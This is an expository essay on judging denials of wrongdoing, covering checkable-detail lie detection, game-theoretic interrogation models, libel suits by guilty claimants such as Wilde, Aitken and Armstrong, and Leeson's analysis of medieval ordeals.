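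An official facing an inquiry is like the person waiting for the test result. If the official expects the inquiry to clear them within a month, a detailed rebuttal now may not be worth the trouble. An innocent official who fears the inquiry might not clear them has more reason to publish one. A guilty official may have no rebuttal to offer, and so may stay as quiet as one who expects to be cleared.

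## Denials that can be checked and denials that risk a penalty

A club treasurer accused of theft can say "I took nothing", but a thief could say that too. The treasurer can also say that the missing £400 went to a local roofer, who has the receipt. A thief could make the same claim, but a phone call to the roofer would expose the lie. Or the treasurer can sue the accuser and risk paying both sides' legal costs if the case fails. Checkable details and a willingness to risk a penalty can both make a denial convincing, because a liar has more to lose from either than an honest person does.

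### Details that someone can check

Psychologists use the *verifiability approach* to judge a statement by how many checkable details it contains. A detail counts if it describes something that another identifiable person took part in or saw, or that a device recorded. "I paid by card at the station café" counts, but "I was at home alone, asleep" doesn't, even if it is true. Liars want to give details because detailed accounts are more believable, but each checkable detail gives an investigator something to disprove.

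*Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) reports that judging statements by their checkable details gives the right answer about 70% of the time. Explaining the method to interviewees makes it more accurate, because truthful people then add more checkable details than liars do.

Ioannidis and colleagues modelled the liar's dilemma as a game. A suspect makes either a precise statement or a vague one. Innocent suspects are always precise, while guilty ones must put effort into inventing a precise story. The judge can convict, acquit, or spend resources on a check, which is sometimes wrong. A suspect who fails the check and is convicted gets a penalty on top of the sentence.

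Suppose a suspect loses 1 from the sentence, 0.1 from inventing a story and 0.5 from the extra penalty, and checks are right nine times in ten. Like the jury in Seidmann and Stein's example, the judge considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The judge considers a check a tenth as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If 20 of 100 suspects are innocent, all 20 make precise statements, 25 of the 80 guilty suspects do the same, and the other 55 stay vague. The judge convicts the 55 at once, checks two-thirds of the suspects who made precise statements, and acquits the other third without a check.

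Neither side can do better by acting differently. A guilty suspect with a precise story escapes a check one time in three. When the judge does check, the story holds up one time in ten, and otherwise the suspect loses the extra 0.5. The average gain is 0.1, which just offsets the effort of inventing the story. If the judge checked all 45 precise statements instead of acquitting everyone who made one, 22.5 more guilty suspects would be convicted, but so would two innocent ones, which counts as a loss of 18. The net gain of 4.5 exactly offsets the burden of 45 checks.

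A precise statement raises the probability of innocence from 20% to 44%, even before anyone checks it. Without statements, the judge would acquit all 100 suspects, because the 80% probability of guilt is below the 90% needed to convict. With them, the judge acquits about ten guilty suspects and convicts one or two innocent ones.

This equilibrium has three main conditions. Checks must take little enough effort to be worth making. The judge must initially think the suspect no more than 44% likely to be innocent, because otherwise the judge would acquit without checking and every guilty suspect would be precise. A guilty suspect who expected a check every time must also prefer to stay vague. In an earlier version of the model, in which inventing a story takes no effort, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *Lie detection*, found that the penalty, as a fraction of the sentence, must exceed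 the odds that the check is wrong. If checks are right nine times in ten, these odds are 1 to 9, so the penalty must be more than a ninth of the sentence. With a smaller penalty, all 80 guilty suspects would be precise, and the judge would have to check everyone.

Once the penalty is large enough, raising it further doesn't help the judge. If it doubled from 0.5 to 1, the judge would check only half of the precise statements, and 25 guilty suspects would still copy the innocent. A more accurate check does help, as in Fearon's model of mimicry. If checks were right 95% of the time, only 13 guilty suspects would make precise statements. Ioannidis and colleagues show that a lighter sentence for confessing works the same way as a harsher penalty for lying.

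The method disadvantages innocent people who have nothing checkable to say. Suppose five of the 20 innocent suspects really were at home alone. About 61 guilty suspects would be vague too, so the judge would be 92% sure that a vague suspect was guilty. If vague statements weren't worth checking, the judge would convict all five. Innocent people also get details wrong, and in the model one in ten of the innocent suspects the judge checks suffers the extra penalty. If innocent suspects can choose to be vague, there is also an equilibrium in which all suspects are vague and the judge learns nothing from their statements.

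### When the suspect doesn't know what the police know

A thief who names the roofer knows that someone could call the roofer to check. But suspects often know much less about the evidence against them. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) models an interview in which the police know how strong their evidence is and the suspect can only guess.

One of their examples is a man under a court order to stay at least 30 metres from his former wife. He knows how close he came, which was somewhere under 60 metres. The police can prove that he came closer than a certain distance. Proof that he came within 20 metres would establish his guilt, but proof that he came within 55 would not. He doesn't know the distance they can prove, but the closer he came, the stronger he expects the evidence to be. Suppose all combinations of the true distance and the provable one are equally likely, as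 long as the provable distance is larger. The police consider prosecuting an innocent man as bad as releasing a guilty one. The man loses 1 if he is prosecuted and another 1 if the evidence contradicts his story.

In the equilibrium, a man who came within 20 metres confesses. One who came between 20 and 30 metres adds 10 metres to the true distance, and an innocent man tells the truth. A claim between 30 and 40 metres that the evidence doesn't contradict is therefore as likely to be false as true, and the police release the man only if their evidence is weak. For example, if he says 35 metres, they release him if they can't prove he came closer than 45 metres. The table shows why some guilty men confess and others lie.

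| Closest approach | False claim | Chance of release | Chance that the evidence exposes the lie | Average payoff (confessing pays 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 30 metres | 20% | 40% | −0.20 |
| 20 metres | 30 metres | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 25 metres | 35 metres | 43% | 29% | 0.14 |

If a lie carried no penalty, every guilty man would deny the offence, and the police would learn nothing from the interview.

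Ispano and Vida show that the police can do better by revealing some of their evidence after a suspect has given his account. Suppose he says 35 metres and the police can prove he came within 45 metres or less. They prove only that he came within 45, without revealing whether they can prove he came closer, and ask whether he stands by his story. A man who told the truth stands by it, and the police release him. A man who really came within 25 metres knows that the provable distance lies between 25 and 45 metres, so there is an even chance that it disproves his claim. His average payoff from standing by the lie would be 0, the same as from withdrawing it, so he is willing to withdraw. The police then prosecute him but don't punish him for the lie. If the evidence is weaker, they don't ask again, but prosecute if the provable distance is between 45 and 55 metres and release him if it is greater.

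The honest man's chance of release is 60% with either kind of interview. The liar's falls from 43% to 14%, yet he is no worse off on average because he no longer risks the penalty for lying. If the police punished withdrawn lies, he would have no reason to withdraw his. They needn't promise to forgive him, because once he has confessed they gain nothing from punishing him. An honest man's denial also becomes more believable. A denial is 50% likely to be true before the second question, and certain to be true if the man repeats it after seeing the evidence.

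Showing all the evidence at the start would ruin this. If the police began by proving that he came within 45 metres and admitted that they had no stronger evidence, a man who had come within 25 metres could safely say 40.

Research on police interviews gives this some support. Early studies found that police often confronted suspects with the evidence immediately, and that suspects who denied the offence rarely changed their story. More recent studies describe police who hear the suspect's account first and then reveal evidence in response. Comparisons of confession rates under the two methods have given mixed results, partly because, according to Ispano and Vida, police use this staged disclosure on suspects who are harder to persuade. Confession rates also do not measure the benefit to innocent people whose denials become more believable.

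The model assumes that police don't exaggerate their evidence and that innocent suspects never confess. Neither assumption always holds, as the experiments on students falsely accused of crashing a computer showed. In most legal systems, an explicit promise of leniency also casts doubt on a confession.

### Liars who forget their story

Police often ask a suspect to tell the same story twice, because someone who remembers an event should find it easier to be consistent than someone who made it up. *Communication with Forgetful Liars* (Jehiel, 2019) models a suspect who gives two accounts and, if he lied in the first, has forgotten what he said by the second. He knows only what liars usually say. If liars tell many different stories, he is likely to contradict himself, and he can be sure of avoiding this only if they all tell the same one.

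Suppose a suspect's innocence can be any whole number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and every suspect wants to seem as innocent as possible. In one equilibrium, suspects from 0 to 12 all claim to be at 100 and everybody else tells the truth. The listener values a claim of 100 at 12.7, the average innocence of those who make it. Suspects at 13 or above therefore do better by telling the truth, and those at 12 or below do better by lying. The listener learns the exact truth about 87 of the 101 types. The suspect who really is at 100 suffers because the listener can't distinguish that true claim from the lies. People who truthfully say they were at home asleep may have the same problem if guilty people usually say so too.

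Questions work less well when a liar can anticipate them. When a story has several parts and the second interview always covers the same part, Jehiel finds equilibria in which much of the truth stays hidden. Varying the order of the questions and choosing the follow-up at random removes these equilibria. The result also depends on liars being unable to work out what they would have said in a given situation. If they can, many more lies can survive.

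### Suing and swearing

A conditional penalty can give weight even to a denial that contains no checkable detail. *Ordeals and Judicial Wagers* (Wiese, 2023) describes a wager in old Indian law in which a party promised to pay an extra sum on top of the usual fine if the king found their statement untrue. Someone who sues for libel takes a similar risk, because if the newspaper proves its story, they may have to pay the legal costs and could be prosecuted.

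Consider a politician whose career is worth 100 and will end unless he clears his name. If he is guilty and sues, the newspaper will prove its story with probability *d*, which costs him the career and a further amount *F*. Suing is better than silence if 100(1 − *d*) is more than *Fd*, or

*d* < 100/(100 + *F*).

The table assumes that guilty politicians' estimates of *d* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that 70% of innocent politicians sue, and that the prior probability of innocence is 50%.

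| Extra loss if exposed (*F*) | Guilty politicians who sue | Probability of innocence if he sues | Probability of innocence if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 51% | 47% |
| 100 | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| 300 | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| 900 | 10% | 88% | 25% |

Suing is therefore good evidence only if the politician would lose much more from exposure than from silence. If the accusation has already destroyed most of what he had, he has little left to lose by suing.

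A threat to sue is cheap talk, since carrying it out is optional. Even a claimant who sues can often drop the case before handing over documents or answering questions in court, so a lawsuit is stronger evidence of a sincere denial the further it proceeds. In England, a publisher generally has to prove that a damaging statement is true, while in the United States a public figure has to prove that it is false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Many innocent public figures in the United States therefore have little chance of winning, so their failure to sue is weak evidence of guilt.

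A denial under oath adds the penalty for perjury, which Ioannidis and colleagues mention as one form their extra penalty could take. As with a bare denial, refusing to swear may be more informative than swearing, unless lawyers persuade many innocent people to refuse. If 90% of innocent people and 60% of guilty ones would swear, a sworn denial multiplies the odds of innocence by only 1.5, while a refusal divides them by four.

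### Three who sued and were guilty

In 1895 the Marquess of Queensberry left a card accusing Oscar Wilde of "posing" as a sodomite, and Wilde had him prosecuted for criminal libel. Sex between men was then a crime in England, and friends urged Wilde to drop the case and leave the country. Queensberry's investigators found young men ready to testify, and Wilde withdrew the prosecution on the third day of the trial. The police arrested him that evening, and a court later sentenced him to two years' hard labour.

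Jonathan Aitken, a British cabinet minister, sued the *Guardian* and Granada Television in 1995 over reports about his dealings with Saudi contacts. He claimed his wife had paid his bill at the Ritz in Paris. In 1997 the defendants produced travel records showing that she had been in Switzerland at the time, and the case collapsed. In 1999 he went to prison for perjury and perverting the course of justice.

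The cyclist Lance Armstrong sued the *Sunday Times* in London over an article suggesting that he had used banned drugs, and the paper paid him £300,000 in 2006 to settle. He had also denied doping under oath in a dispute with a company over a bonus, and the company paid him $7.5 million. In 2012 the United States Anti-Doping Agency published evidence from his former teammates, and he confessed on television the following January. Both the newspaper and the company sought their money back, but prosecutors never charged him with perjury.

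All three also stood to lose by staying silent, because the accusation threatened a reputation their careers depended on. Wilde and Aitken also seem to have badly underestimated *d*. Wilde's suit gave Queensberry a strong reason to look for witnesses, and Aitken's gave journalists two years to look for records. People who sue may judge the chance of exposure by the evidence their accuser already has and overlook what the accuser will find later. Suppose guilty politicians think exposure is half as likely as it really is. With an extra loss of 300, half of them will sue instead of a quarter, and suing will raise the probability of innocence from 50% to only 58%.

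Armstrong's judgment was better, at least for several years. Many of his teammates had doped too, which gave them reason to keep quiet, and his success in court made it riskier for others to repeat the accusation. So a lawsuit can lower the chance of exposure as well as raise it. By the time his teammates spoke, he had benefited for years from being believed.

These cases prove that guilty people sometimes sue, but not how often. They are famous because the lies came out, and we don't hear about guilty claimants who were never exposed. We also forget most of the innocent people who sued and won. To know how strongly a suit indicates innocence, we would need to know what share of guilty people sue and what share of innocent people do, and nobody can observe this directly.

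### Ordeals

Medieval courts had a test that could deter the guilty even without evidence. From the ninth to the thirteenth century, European courts sent some defendants to an ordeal when there was no other way to decide a case. The defendant might have to pick a ring or stone out of boiling water, or carry a red-hot iron for nine paces. A priest bandaged the hand and inspected it three days later. In another kind of ordeal, the priest lowered the defendant into water, and sinking proved innocence. People believed that God would protect the innocent and expose the guilty.

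The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* (2012) that belief in divine judgment separated the guilty from the innocent in trials by ordeal. A guilty believer expected to burn and then be punished, so he preferred to confess or settle with his accuser. An innocent believer expected a miracle and accepted the ordeal. On Leeson's account, the priest could infer that anyone willing to go ahead was innocent, and so arranged for the ordeal to acquit them. Priests could do this because they were alone with the defendant while the fire heated, could let the iron cool during a long prayer, and decided whether a wound was clean.

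Leeson argues that priests had to condemn some of the people they tested, because a guilty sceptic might choose the ordeal if they acquitted everyone. Suppose a defendant loses 100 by failing the ordeal and 40 by declining it. If defendants believe with probability *φ* that God decides the result, and expect the priest to condemn a share *γ* of people otherwise, their expected loss from the ordeal is 100*φ* + 100(1 − *φ*)*γ* if guilty and 100(1 − *φ*)*γ* if innocent. For the guilty to decline and the innocent to accept, the first must be above 40 and the second below it.

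| Belief that God decides (*φ*) | Smallest share of defendants the priest must condemn | Largest share before the innocent refuse too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 30% | 14% | 57% |
| 10% | 33% | 44% |
| 0 | no share separates them | – |

Surviving records show that ordeals were much less dangerous than they sound. At Várad in Hungary, 208 defendants completed the hot-iron ordeal between 1208 and 1235, and 130 of them passed. In English royal records from 1194 to 1219, 17 of the 19 people with known results passed. English judges also seem to have chosen ordeals that defendants could survive. They sent nearly all the men to cold water, where sinking meant passing and lean men usually sink, and all seven women to hot iron, which a priest could cool. Courts exempted Jews, who did not share the belief on which the test depended. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part in ordeals,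 and their use then declined.

This is good evidence that priests manipulated the results, but not that they acquitted the right people, because the records don't show who was guilty. Some historians think ordeals were a way of showing mercy to offenders, which would also explain a high pass rate. The exemption of Jews and the decline after 1215 would make sense for any ceremony that depended on Christian priests.

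The Várad figures also fit Leeson's account poorly. If only innocent people accepted the ordeal, priests condemned 78 innocent people out of 208, or 37.5%. With the costs in the table, priests would have needed a rate that high to deter the guilty only if belief was about 4%, although Leeson thinks it was strong. If declining cost 70 instead of 40, the same rate would fit a belief of 52%. But the closer the cost of declining is to the cost of failing, the less reason a guilty person has to decline. Where both a confession and a failed ordeal led to hanging, even a firm believer would have risked little more than a burnt hand by accepting.

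One medieval court hanged a man for murder after he failed an ordeal, and the supposed victim came home a few weeks later. Leeson acknowledges that if such cases had been frequent, they would have weakened belief in ordeals, and priests would have had to condemn more people, which would have produced more such cases. He thinks they were rare because courts used ordeals only when other evidence was scarce. The lack of evidence also made mistakes hard to discover, so the rarity of known mistakes doesn't prove that ordeals were accurate.

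### What to ask about a denial

A denial should hardly change your mind, however firm it is, if a guilty person would lose nothing by making it. If a guilty person would lose a great deal, it still matters whether the speaker believes that. Certain exposure doesn't deter a liar who expects to get away with it. And in a trial by hot iron, even a harmless iron could deter a thief who believed that God would make it burn.

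A checkable detail in a denial, such as a roofer's receipt, is useful only if somebody can find the roofer and has a reason to ask. Queensberry had a strong reason to investigate Wilde, whereas many people around Armstrong had reasons not to investigate him. If a denial is easy to check and a hostile newspaper has tried and failed to disprove it after a year, that failure is further evidence for the denial, but a lack of contradiction means little if nobody has tried to check.

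The weight of a denial depends partly on who benefits if people believe it. The more a guilty person gains from being believed, the larger the penalty needed to deter a lie. If a team's sponsor, manager and doctor all deny that its star has doped, and all would lose their income if people believed he had, their denials add little to his. A denial is much stronger when it comes from someone who would gain if the accusation were believed, such as a rival who would inherit the star's title but says he never saw the star take anything. Even then, the rival may not have been in a position to see any doping, or may have something of his own to hide.
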